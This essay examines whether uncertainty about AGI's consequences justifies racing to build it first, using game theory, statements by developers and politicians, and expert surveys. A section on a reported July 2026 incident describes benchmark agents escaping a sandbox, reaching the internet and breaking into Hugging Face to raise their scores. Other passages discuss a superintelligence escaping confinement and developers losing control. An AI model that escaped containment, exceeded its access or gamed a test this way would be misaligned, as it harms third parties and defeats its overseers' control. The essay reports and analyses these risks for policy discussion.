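# Unpredictable consequences as a reason to race for AGI

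## The race to build AGI and the argument from unpredictability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can substitute for human cognition on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. This definition comes from *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the American policy research organisation RAND. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), reports similar elements in most of its contributors' definitions, which describe a system that performs valuable tasks at or beyond human level, across a general range, with some autonomy. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all such tasks. Public figures often switch between the two terms,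 and some politicians say only "AI".

Several companies are trying to build AGI, and the United States government has declared that it intends to win a race for AI. According to the argument from unpredictability, one should be the first to build AGI because nobody can know what the world will be like afterward. In most other settings, people treat ignorance of an action's consequences as a reason for caution, so the argument needs further premises, and most of the dispute is about those.

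It also matters what people are uncertain about. Outcome uncertainty is about what AGI will bring once it exists. Race uncertainty is about whether anyone can build AGI, who will do it, and when. Rival uncertainty is about how far a rival has got and what it will do. Someone can have one kind of uncertainty without another. A chief executive may be sure that AGI will be worth a fortune but have no idea whether it will arrive in three years or ten, and a general may have firm views about what AGI would do to warfare but know almost nothing about the other side's laboratories.

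### Who is racing

The companies that pursue AGI most openly are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Abraham and colleagues recount that Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, pushed its AI staff towards 60-hour weeks and called this necessary to win the AGI race. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in August 2026 on bringing superintelligence to everyone (Washington Examiner, *Zuckerberg announces $1 billion data center fund*, 2026). Estimates of how far off AGI is vary widely. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, forecast in 2025 that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that general AI was five to ten years away.

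The American government speaks of a race too, though not always of a race to AGI. An opinion writer on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, cites two official comparisons to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. A congressional commission recommended a similar project for general AI in late 2024, and an executive order on AI and science invoked the original's urgency and ambition in November 2025. But some people in the Trump administration doubt that AGI is near, and David Sacks, then its lead official for AI, described victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". A country could win that race by exporting chips and software, without building AGI.

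Whether China is in the race is disputed. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI, but the government's aims are less clear. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by Transformer in 2026, argues that American companies overstated the rivalry. Its reporter found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI plan, which is about spreading applications through industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI, but commits the country only to exploring paths for its development. Beijing has also not moved to centralise the country's computing power, which a serious state effort on the American model would require. This evidence comes from published plans and visible actions, so it cannot rule out a secret programme. In public, China rejects the framing of AI as a race. When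 President Trump renewed his talk of winning in September 2026, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "malicious competition", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*.

### Payoffs, dominance and equilibrium

Arguments about racing use ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. For example, two developers, A and B, might each have to choose whether to race or hold back without knowing the other's choice.

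| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's. A payoff is a number for how good a result is by the player's own standards, counting everything the player cares about, such as money, safety, the national interest and a clear conscience. The numbers are invented, and for most of what follows only their order matters.

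If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. So A does better by racing whatever B does. One option dominates another when it is at least as good in every situation and better in some, so racing dominates holding back. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each. This result is an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. If A alone stopped racing, for example, its payoff would drop from 2 to 1. Yet both players would prefer the top left cell, where each gets 3. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back does not solve the problem, because each player would gain by breaking the promise.

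The game changes if both 4s become 2s, perhaps because hasty work is likely to produce a system that hurts its own builder, which makes racing alone less attractive. A now prefers to hold back if B does (3 against 2) but still prefers to race if B races (2 against 1), so neither option dominates. There are two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race, and both players prefer the first. This is called a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks that B will hold back with probability q, then holding back is worth 3q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 2q, and racing is worth 2 whatever B does. A should therefore hold back if q is above one half. The exact threshold depends on the invented numbers, but every stag hunt has one, so rival uncertainty now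 matters.

The columns of the same kind of table can also represent ways AGI might turn out, such as abundance, upheaval, catastrophe, disappointment, and others that nobody has thought of. If one row is better in every column, A can choose it without knowing which column is true or assigning a probability to any of them. Dominance therefore appeals to someone who believes that the consequences of AGI are unpredictable. But this reasoning is safe only when the choice of row does not affect which column comes true. For example, a student might reason that whether he passes or fails an exam, he will be happier for having spent the evening at the cinema, so there is no point in studying. His reasoning fails because studying affects whether he passes.

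### What developers and governments have said

OpenAI gave the plainest public admission that the outcome of AGI is uncertain in a warning to its own investors. The operating agreement of its for-profit company, quoted in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, advised them to regard their money as a donation because nobody could be sure "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". OpenAI's website carried the same warning. Heise's *Investments are donations* found it odd that the warning was based on the possibility that OpenAI's success might change what money is for, rather than on the risk that the company might fail. The warning belongs to a corporate structure that has since been replaced. OpenAI (2025) announced in May of that year that the for-profit company would become a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its mission along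 with its shareholders' interests, and Taylor's *Built to benefit everyone* later reported that the reorganisation was complete.

This notice is a disclosure of risk and doesn't support any conclusion about being first to build AGI, although people sometimes cite it as a case for racing. If anything, it weakens an ordinary motive for the race, since investors who can't tell whether money will matter after AGI have less reason to race to make it.

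OpenAI made a similar admission in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, remarking that "most expert predictions have been wrong so far" and that this makes it very hard to plan in a vacuum. But it also favoured wide use of AI and access for many people, and said it was growing more cautious as its systems came closer to AGI. OpenAI gives other reasons for wanting to lead. *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* says that the company's pursuit of leadership can inspire other organisations to advance the mission too. This argument about influencing others requires some confidence about which direction is good.

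Zuckerberg's case for haste rests on a different kind of ignorance, about when superintelligence will arrive. In September 2025 he conceded that a collapse of AI investment was "definitely a possibility", and compared the building of data centres with the railway and dot-com bubbles. He still thought Meta should press on, as Lazarus (2025) reported in *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*. Meta had by then committed at least $600 billion to American data centres and infrastructure through 2028. He said that wasting a couple of hundred billion would be very unfortunate. But if superintelligence is possible in three years and a company has built as though it would take five, that company would be poorly placed for what he expected to be the most important technology in history for new products and innovation. Sherwood News, in *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg*, quoted him as adding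 that the risk for a company like Meta probably lay in "not being aggressive enough". His argument depends on his confidence that superintelligence will be valuable, because otherwise he could not say that being late would be worse than overspending. He also acknowledged that Meta's survival did not depend on the success of AI, so he feared that the company would fall behind, not that it would fail.

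On 13 September 2026, a reporter asked President Trump whether the AI industry should slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the day before. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins" (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He had said nearly the same in July, when he also called AI bigger than the internet, in remarks that Senate Democrats transcribed in *President Trump Discusses the Ratepayer Protect Pledge at the EPA* (2026). At the signing of an executive order on AI, he predicted that there was "only going to be one winner", probably the United States or China, according to a transcript by the transcription company Rev. He repeated the "whoever wins" slogan on social media on 21 September, and Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Frames Unregulated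 AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China* responded with an argument against him.

None of this appeals to unpredictability. Trump told the reporters in Ireland that AI would be "more good than bad, but by a lot", and that its critics were bringing up things that would not happen. These are fairly confident forecasts, though he does not say what the winner of the race would gain.

The White House has been a little more specific. On its AI website, under the title *AI Action Plan*, it states that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards" and gain broadly in prosperity and security. *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, promises that winning the race will bring a new era of human flourishing. This too is a confident forecast of the benefits of winning, and again it does not rely on AGI in particular.

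Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an investment fund, makes the fullest case for going first in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that superintelligence will amount to billions of automated scientists who compress decades of military research into a few years. His example of what a lead of decades means is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had dug in. A coalition with better sensors, guided munitions and early stealth aircraft, by his estimate 20 to 30 years ahead, defeated it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people, and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and might even let its holder destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used. If AI systems improve one another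 fast enough, a lead of months might be enough.

The case for racing draws on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2014, and *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* quotes his description of it as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". Amodei has used the milder phrase "robust military superiority". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies should build powerful AI quickly, keep advanced chips from its rivals, and offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for their support. The claim that a lead would be decisive is a bold prediction about AGI.

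Aschenbrenner does admit that there is much he does not know. He expects new kinds of weapon that nobody can yet imagine, grants that the limits of science are unknown, and says he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions. He treats these gaps as reasons for more urgency. Since he cannot rely on Beijing to behave well with superintelligence, he does not want to depend on its doing so. One passage comes closer to a true argument from ignorance. He supports freedom and democracy, he says, "because I don't know what the right values are". A dictator with superintelligence could make one set of values permanent, whereas a free society can keep discovering its mistakes. He is therefore using his uncertainty about values to argue for a democratic victory, but he has few doubts about what AGI would do for a dictator's power.

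In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach looks at Aschenbrenner's record since then and finds the forecasts that gave dates more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, whose decisions are less predictable. This is one reader's judgement on a personal website, but it fits the idea that a technology's trend is easier to know than a rival's intentions.

Other advocates of winning the race express even less uncertainty, and an article in Transformer collected several of their views. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance" and the West does not. Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, thinks either America will own AI or China and Russia will. The article also cites a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China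 had launched an AGI Manhattan Project, and that one official later concluded this was a sales pitch. Many of the people who say America must win also sell AI, invest in it, or are asking for lighter regulation. They may still be right and sincere, but because of these interests, how often a claim is repeated in Washington is weak evidence of how strong the reasoning for it is.

One writer, the political scientist Sarah Kreps, argues in her contribution to the RAND collection that uncertainty is a reason to move faster. In her view, the period before AGI arrives is dangerous because each state is unsure what the others can do and may miscalculate. A faster and more transparent race would shorten that period. Brundage, in the same volume, answers that speed is itself the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument, however, is about states' uncertainty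 about their rivals, so it favours AGI arriving early no matter who builds it and gives no state a reason to be first.

One last argument, the appeal to high stakes, is easily mistaken for the argument from unpredictability. The more important someone thinks AI is, the more it seems to matter that free countries get there first. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published by Astral Codex Ten in November 2025, stated this common thought in order to ask how much safety rules would set America back in the race. This argument doesn't depend on unpredictability, since someone can think AGI will matter enormously and also that its effects are fairly easy to foresee.

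So the admissions of ignorance and the calls to build AGI first mostly come from different statements, even when the same company made both. None of these speakers makes the whole argument that we should build AGI first because nobody can predict what it will bring. The version below is a reconstruction from claims that various people have made.

### The argument and its four versions

1. Nobody can predict the consequences of AGI.
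2. Someone will build it whatever we do.
3. Whoever is first will be better placed, whatever the consequences are.
4. Trying to be first does not itself make the consequences much worse.

So we should try to be first.

"We" may be a company, a country or an alliance. Premise 1 is about outcome uncertainty. The weak form is that the possible results are known, but nobody can tell which will happen. The strong form is that nobody can even list the possible results or give them defensible probabilities. Premise 1 doesn't support any course of action on its own, so the conclusion that we should race also depends on the other three premises.

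Premise 2 rules out a world without AGI, so the only remaining question is who builds it. If a world without AGI were available, a cautious person might well prefer it. Aschenbrenner defends something like this premise when he calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful", arguing that any government that understood the stakes would be tempted to break out and race ahead. Abraham and colleagues build the same idea into their model by assuming that exactly one of two countries is certain to develop AGI.

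Premise 3 says that there is a first-mover advantage, meaning that a developer gains something by arriving first. Abraham and colleagues list influence over standards, access to new markets, geopolitical leverage and military advantage. The clause "whatever the consequences are" is peculiar to the argument from unpredictability, and it requires the advantage to hold under every possible outcome, including those nobody has thought of. How large such leads are in practice, and how long they last, is a separate and partly empirical question. Altman seems to have changed his mind about whether there will be a single winner. *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit* quotes a 2025 letter in which he explained that OpenAI's old structure made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world of many.

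Premise 4 supplies the condition the lazy student overlooked. If racing makes a catastrophe more likely, because hurried people skip tests or because a rival speeds up in response, the choice to race affects which column comes true, and comparing the rows column by column no longer works.

A little algebra shows how the parts fit. Let s be one way in which AGI might turn out. Write F(s) for how good that would be for us if we had built it first, and L(s) for how good if someone else had. Trying to be first raises our chance of succeeding from q to p. It may also do harm, through haste or provocation or plain expense; call that D(s). If AGI turns out in way s, trying is then better than not trying by

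(p − q) × (F(s) − L(s)) − D(s).

Premise 3 is that F(s) is greater than L(s) for every s. Premise 4 must mean that D(s) is smaller than the gain it is weighed against. If both hold for every s, the whole expression is positive for every s, and we should try to be first regardless of how likely any particular s is. The conclusion can therefore follow even though one of the premises is that we can't predict the consequences.

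Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a good outcome is worth 10 to whoever is first and 6 to the others, while a bad one is worth −4 and −8. Being first is then worth 4 more whichever outcome we get. If trying raises our chance of being first from 30 to 50 per cent, it brings an expected gain of 0.2 × 4, or 0.8. Trying is therefore worthwhile if the harm from the race is 0.5, but not if it is 1. If a world without AGI were available and worth 0, everyone would be better off with it than with the bad outcome, but premise 2 rules out that comparison.

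People who find the argument persuasive hold at least four versions of it, which differ mainly in what replaces premise 3.

The dominance version uses the strongest form of the premise, that being first is better whatever happens. On this view, if AGI brings abundance, the first developer gets the largest share and the most say over the rest. If it brings danger, the first developer sees the danger earliest and has the best tools against it. If it is just another useful technology, the first developer has a good business. Being first is better in every case, so there is no need to know which one will happen. Trump's slogan fits this version, whatever he thinks about the predictability of AI, because it is a promise of winning with no mention of what would be won.

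In the regret version of the argument, the harm from coming second may be irreversible. Regret, in the technical sense, is the gap between the outcome you got and the best one you could have got had you known what would happen. Zuckerberg reasons this way about companies: one that builds too much wastes money, while one that builds too little loses its place in the most important industry of the age, and he judges the second loss to be greater. Aschenbrenner applies the same reasoning to states when he warns that being months behind could mean "being permanently left behind". The argument can hold even if racing sometimes proves a waste, so long as a company or country could recover from the worst mistake it might make by racing.

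In the control version of the argument, whoever arrives first can steer or stop. Someone who cannot foresee what AGI will do, and so cannot decide in advance how to handle it, will want to be able to respond once more is known. Aschenbrenner writes of being able to "cash in" part of a lead. A country that is two years ahead can pause for six months during a rapid advance to work on safety and still be ahead, which a country with a two-month lead cannot do. He also expects the leader to impose safety rules on everyone else, as the United States helped to do with nuclear weapons through the non-proliferation regime. Trump briefly made a similar claim in September 2026, that winning would help to address the risks. In this version, being first is valuable because it leaves choices open, and unpredictability makes it more valuable because there would be less need to keep those choices if everyone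 already knew what to do.

The steward version is "better us than them". It matters who builds AGI first, on this view, because the first developer's character or values will shape what AGI does. Karp's remark is a blunt example. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made a similar argument when he said that the real danger for AI safety lies in "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". OpenAI told the Trump administration that the right policies would help American-led AI based on democratic principles prevail over authoritarian AI. Companies can also use the argument against one another, by claiming to be the more careful developer. Any competitor, including China, could use the other three versions after changing only the names, but the steward version requires a claim about the particular people who would be first. Two rivals may still both hold it sincerely,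 if each judges by its own values.

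## What is unpredictable about AGI, and what the argument still has to predict

All four versions begin with premise 1, that nobody can predict the consequences of AGI. People often support it by pointing out that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive, but that disagreement is race uncertainty. Someone could know when AGI will arrive without knowing anything about its effects.

The timing and outcome of the AI race are very uncertain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave 2028, and the median member of the public 2037. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026)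 found that 91 per cent of Anthropic staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, foreign policy experts disagree just as much about who will have the most advanced AI in 2035.

Amodei's September 2026 proposal for slowing AI development illustrates uncertainty about rivals. He wants democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance", as quoted in the Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*. A government that signed such an agreement might be sure that it wanted AGI to arrive slowly and still not know whether the other side was complying.

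Outcome uncertainty would remain even if someone settled all of this. A government could know that a particular company will have AGI in 2029 and that no rival is within two years of it, and still not know whether the result will be mass unemployment, a cure for most diseases, or both. Only outcome uncertainty supports premise 1. Race uncertainty weakens premise 2, because someone who doesn't know whether anyone can build AGI can't be sure that somebody will.

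### Risk, ignorance and what nobody can know in advance

The American economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished between chances that people can measure and chances that they can't. A gambler knows the odds of a die from its shape. A champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst, but knows from past years roughly how many will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can't work out the odds in either way, because his situation is too unusual to compare with many others, so he has to rely on judgement. Knight called the measurable cases risk and the manufacturer's case uncertainty. Many writers on decisions now call the manufacturer's case ignorance, meaning that no one can defend any particular probabilities for the possible outcomes.

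AGI looks like the manufacturer's case. It has no symmetry like that of a die, and there are no earlier AGIs to count. The odds people give for its consequences mostly reflect their own beliefs. Some philosophers and statisticians reject Knight's distinction because anyone who has to act can be pressed to name the odds at which they would bet, and so always has probabilities of a sort. But if one adviser puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent and another at 25, and neither can point to a record or a mechanism that the other accepts, a government that listens to both is still in the manufacturer's position. What it should then do depends on the rules for choosing without probabilities.

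More research would reveal some of the facts about AGI that are not yet known. Others may be unknowable until somebody builds the system and runs it. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites two results in support of this second possibility. Rice's theorem shows that no general method can decide, for every program, whether the program will show a given non-trivial behaviour. Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is that the only way to learn what some processes do is to run them.

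These results are weaker than they look. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but engineers often prove things about particular ones. Yampolskiy also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that the large-scale behaviour of some irreducible processes is predictable. Some of the present disagreement about AGI probably comes from gaps in knowledge that study might reduce. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

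The argument from unpredictability has to consider why AGI's consequences are hard to predict. If study would make them easier to predict, we have a reason to study before building. If only building would help, then somebody should build something, perhaps slowly and under tight security, but this doesn't give any particular company or country a reason to be the one that builds it.

### Vinge's wall and the chess master

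The strong form of premise 1, that nobody can even list the possible results, owes much to the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Such machines would design still better machines at shorter and shorter intervals, and the change would be comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. He called this the singularity, after a remark by John von Neumann, and described it as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers who tried to extrapolate from real technology had already run into "an opaque wall across the future", and he himself could offer only analogies for what would happen a month or two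 after the event.

Yet Vinge made many predictions. He expected automation to replace higher and higher levels of work, and he expected the race. He argued that even if every government were in deadly fear of superhuman machines, the competitive advantage of each advance would be so great that banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He was stating premise 2 decades before the present competition.

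But he also predicted that a superhuman machine would not be anyone's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". He argued that locking it up would fail, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than its guards would eventually come up with helpful advice that also set it free. Building strict rules into it would make it less capable than machines without such rules, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind. Someone who takes premises 1 and 2 from Vinge therefore finds no support in these predictions for premise 3, that the first developer will be better placed, or premise 4, that racing does little harm.

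Yampolskiy collects several replies from people who doubt that superintelligence would make the future so unpredictable. The physicist Michael Nielsen accepted that predictions about a world with dominant AI would be less reliable, but thought people could at least exclude some possibilities, such as those that break the laws of physics. Bostrom suggested that economic reasoning would still explain some of the behaviour of competing agents. He also pointed out that people will create the first superintelligences and should be able to influence what those systems value. Since a superintelligence would be very good at making the world fit its values, one could forecast the result by finding out what its creators will value. Bostrom's second suggestion is close to the steward version of the argument for racing, and it works only if creators can pass their values on to the systems they build.

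Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave the best-known account of what can be predicted about a superior intelligence in blog posts from 2008. Someone playing chess against a master like Garry Kasparov can be very confident that the master will win, but can't predict his moves, because anyone who could would play as well as he does. Yudkowsky called this a "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes", in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes.

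The forecast depends on knowing what the master wants. If he has taken a bribe to lose, his skill makes a loss more certain, and the forecast is wrong. It also depends on knowing that he is the stronger player. Chess has a long record of how often stronger players win, but AGI has no such record. The same disagreement came up in September 2026, in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks human extinction is the most likely result of superhuman AI, but offers only possible routes to it, such as an automated biology laboratory. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, replied that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Forecasting a result without a route is reasonable, as in the chess example, but anyone who forecasts extinction this way has to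 defend an assumption about the system's goals that a record of past wins could not confirm.

Yampolskiy offers a proof that AI is unpredictable. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict "precisely and consistently" what specific actions it will take, even if they know its final goals.

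The proof establishes less than its title may suggest. It rules out predicting every decision, but a beginner can predict some of a master's moves, such as the recapture of a queen. It also assumes that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as intelligent as the system, which holds only for someone who predicts by unaided thought. An engineer who runs a copy of the system in a simulation may learn what it will do without being as intelligent as it is. The proof is limited by definition to systems smarter than any person, so it doesn't cover AGI that is about as capable as people. It also concerns the system's actions, not the consequences that premise 1 is about. Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He allows that people may do better than chance, and compares the problem to predicting a physical process without following each atom. He concludes that completely safe AI is impossible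 but safer AI is possible. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he repeats the proof to cast doubt on whether people can control AI, which would be a problem for anyone who hopes to win the race by building it.

### How experts spread their probabilities

If theory does not show that the consequences of AGI are unknowable, we can look at how much informed people claim to know. The largest source is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research project that questions authors who publish at leading AI venues. The fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, appeared in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the median respondent put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, at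 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. The average was 18 per cent, and about a quarter of respondents gave at least 25 per cent. Another quarter gave 1 per cent or less, according to Hanania's newsletter *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, which cites a December 2024 survey that is apparently the same one. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

Individual researchers also give weight to both good and bad outcomes. In the first round of the survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people. The median answers were 20 per cent for extremely good, 25 for good on balance, 20 for neutral, 10 for bad on balance and 5 for extremely bad. (Medians of separate answers need not add up to 100.) By the 2023 round, the median for extremely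 good had halved to 10 per cent, while the median for extremely bad was still 5. In that round, 68 per cent of participants thought good outcomes more likely than bad, but nearly half of that group still gave at least 5 per cent to an extremely bad one.

Discussion doesn't seem to remove the uncertainty. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts rated risks anonymously, saw one another's reasoning and revised their answers over three rounds. They judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic results by 2030 under business as usual. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a loss of 100 billion dollars, so it could fall far short of extinction. On each risk the experts spread their probabilities over moderate and catastrophic harm, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*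 interpreted this as a sign that they were less sure how large the harm would be than whether it would happen.

It is doubtful that these numbers are probabilities of the kind the champagne maker has. Portfolio notes that they don't come from measured frequencies, and that the survey paper itself advises caution about the accuracy of expert opinion here. The survey's results give another reason for doubt. The researchers' median date for even odds of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but their median date for even odds that machines could automate every occupation was 2098. A machine that can do every task can do the tasks of every occupation, so a gap of 56 years makes little sense. In the 2023 round the gap was more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). An answer that can move by half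 a century with a change of wording is a poor guide to a decision that depends on whether a chance is 5 per cent or 15.

The sample is also imperfect, because only about 10 per cent of the invited researchers replied, and the leading companies, which publish less than they used to, are probably under-represented. So the surveys support a middle form of premise 1, in which researchers can name broad kinds of outcome and take several of them seriously but can't defend precise probabilities. The surveys can't test whether there are outcomes that nobody has thought of, because the questionnaire supplies the list of outcomes.

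### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 gives evidence of how well a leading developer foresaw the behaviour of systems it had already built, whereas surveys collect opinions about systems that mostly don't exist yet. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. The models ran as agents, which can take many steps on their own using software tools. They were kept in a sandbox, an environment that was supposed to have no outside connection. According to the Hindustan Times, the agents found a weakness in an internal service for downloading approved software, moved through OpenAI's internal systems and reached the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold material related to the test, so they broke into its systems and obtained information that helped them score higher.

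About 700 agents took part in the breach, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know the breach was happening, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The same article reports that OpenAI disclosed the breach in late July. OpenAI and METR, an independent research group, later added details of how hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet.

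This partly fits the chess example. The researchers knew that the agents would try to score well, but did not foresee how. A surprising chess move harms nobody, though, whereas these agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, and for Hugging Face the break-in was the outcome. A developer who can predict only that its system will pursue its goal may have predicted nothing that other people care about.

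The incident is weaker evidence that the behaviour of such systems is unknowable. People, including Vinge, had warned for decades that a capable system might escape confinement, and a closer check of the download service might have revealed the weakness beforehand. It is also one case, from a test that asked the agents to hack, and agents that behave as expected don't make the news. However, Amodei said that smaller incidents of the same kind had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

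### Whether the argument undermines itself

Suppose that the strong form of premise 1 is true all the same, and nobody can predict the consequences of AGI. Premise 3, that whoever is first will be better placed whatever the consequences are, is itself a prediction about those consequences, so nobody can know that it is true.

In the earlier notation, premise 3 requires F(s), the value to us of having built AGI first, to be greater than L(s), the value to us if someone else had, for every way s that AGI might turn out. But being first could be worse in some cases. The first system might ruin its builder and give everyone else a warning. A frightened rival might attack the leader's data centres. The leader might spend a fortune to discover something that others then copy cheaply. A single such case, even an unlikely one, is enough to defeat the claim of dominance. The advocate then has to weigh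 the good cases against the bad ones, and that requires the probabilities that the strong form of premise 1 rules out.

An advocate could answer that people can know a general truth without knowing every case it covers. Someone who may choose either of two sealed boxes is at least as well off as someone who may have only the left one, whatever the boxes contain. The first developer of AGI may likewise have every option that others have, plus one more. But the example works because the chooser can leave a box shut and nobody minds that he has the choice. A developer may be unable to leave AGI unused once it is built, and rivals may object strongly to the developer having it. The advocate would therefore have to know quite a lot about AGI to know that the comparison holds.

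A better reply is to give up the strong form of premise 1. A person can know who will hold power without knowing what will follow. Before an election, a voter may be confident about which party will form the next government but have no idea what crises it will face. She may want her own party to win partly because the government will have to deal with events that nobody has foreseen.

Some forecasts about AGI are partial in this way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that, on current trends, AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year once it matched human research effort. Total human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The essay concludes that AI is likely to bring a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. The dangers it lists include weapons based on technologies "we haven't yet concretely anticipated" and a takeover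 "by whoever controls superintelligence". So it leaves some of the technologies unspecified but is fairly definite about who would have power over them. Its conclusion depends on the trends of early 2025 continuing for long enough.

### What the winner has to control

The reply about power depends on the developer controlling the AGI. A party that wins an election holds power because officials and soldiers carry out its orders. A developer that builds AGI first holds power only if the system does what the developer wants, including stopping, in situations the developer didn't foresee. If it doesn't, the chess example instead supports the forecast that the system, as the stronger player, will win and the developer will be among those who lose to it. Soares expects roughly this outcome.

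To control the system, the developer has to predict what it will aim at, and whether it will keep the same aims as it becomes more capable or helps to design its successor. The developer doesn't have to predict its moves. A chess club that hires a grandmaster can't predict his moves, and needs to know only that he will play for the club. Yampolskiy's proof, even if it is sound, therefore doesn't rule out control.

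People at the leading companies are not confident that they can control AGI. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems follow human values, said publicly in September 2026 that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and had earlier worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of racing to build systems they can't fully control or understand. Amodei, who still wants democracies to lead, warned that self-improving AI could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. These judgements could be too gloomy, but anyone who defends racing by saying that the winner will hold power has to explain why they are wrong, or why the chance of control is high enough anyway.

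How high it has to be depends on the stakes. In the earlier example with invented numbers, being first was worth 4 more than coming later, trying raised the chance of it by 0.2, and the race did 0.5 of harm. Let c be the probability that the winner controls its system, and suppose that without control everyone fares equally badly, whoever was first. The expected gain from trying is then 0.2 × 4c, or 0.8c, which exceeds the harm only if c is above 0.625. If a builder that loses control also suffers more than the others do, by 2, the expected gain is

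0.2 × (4c − 2(1 − c)),

and c has to be above 0.75. Other payoffs would give other thresholds, but an advocate needs some estimate of c to compare with them. Someone who insists that no probability about AGI is defensible has none to offer.

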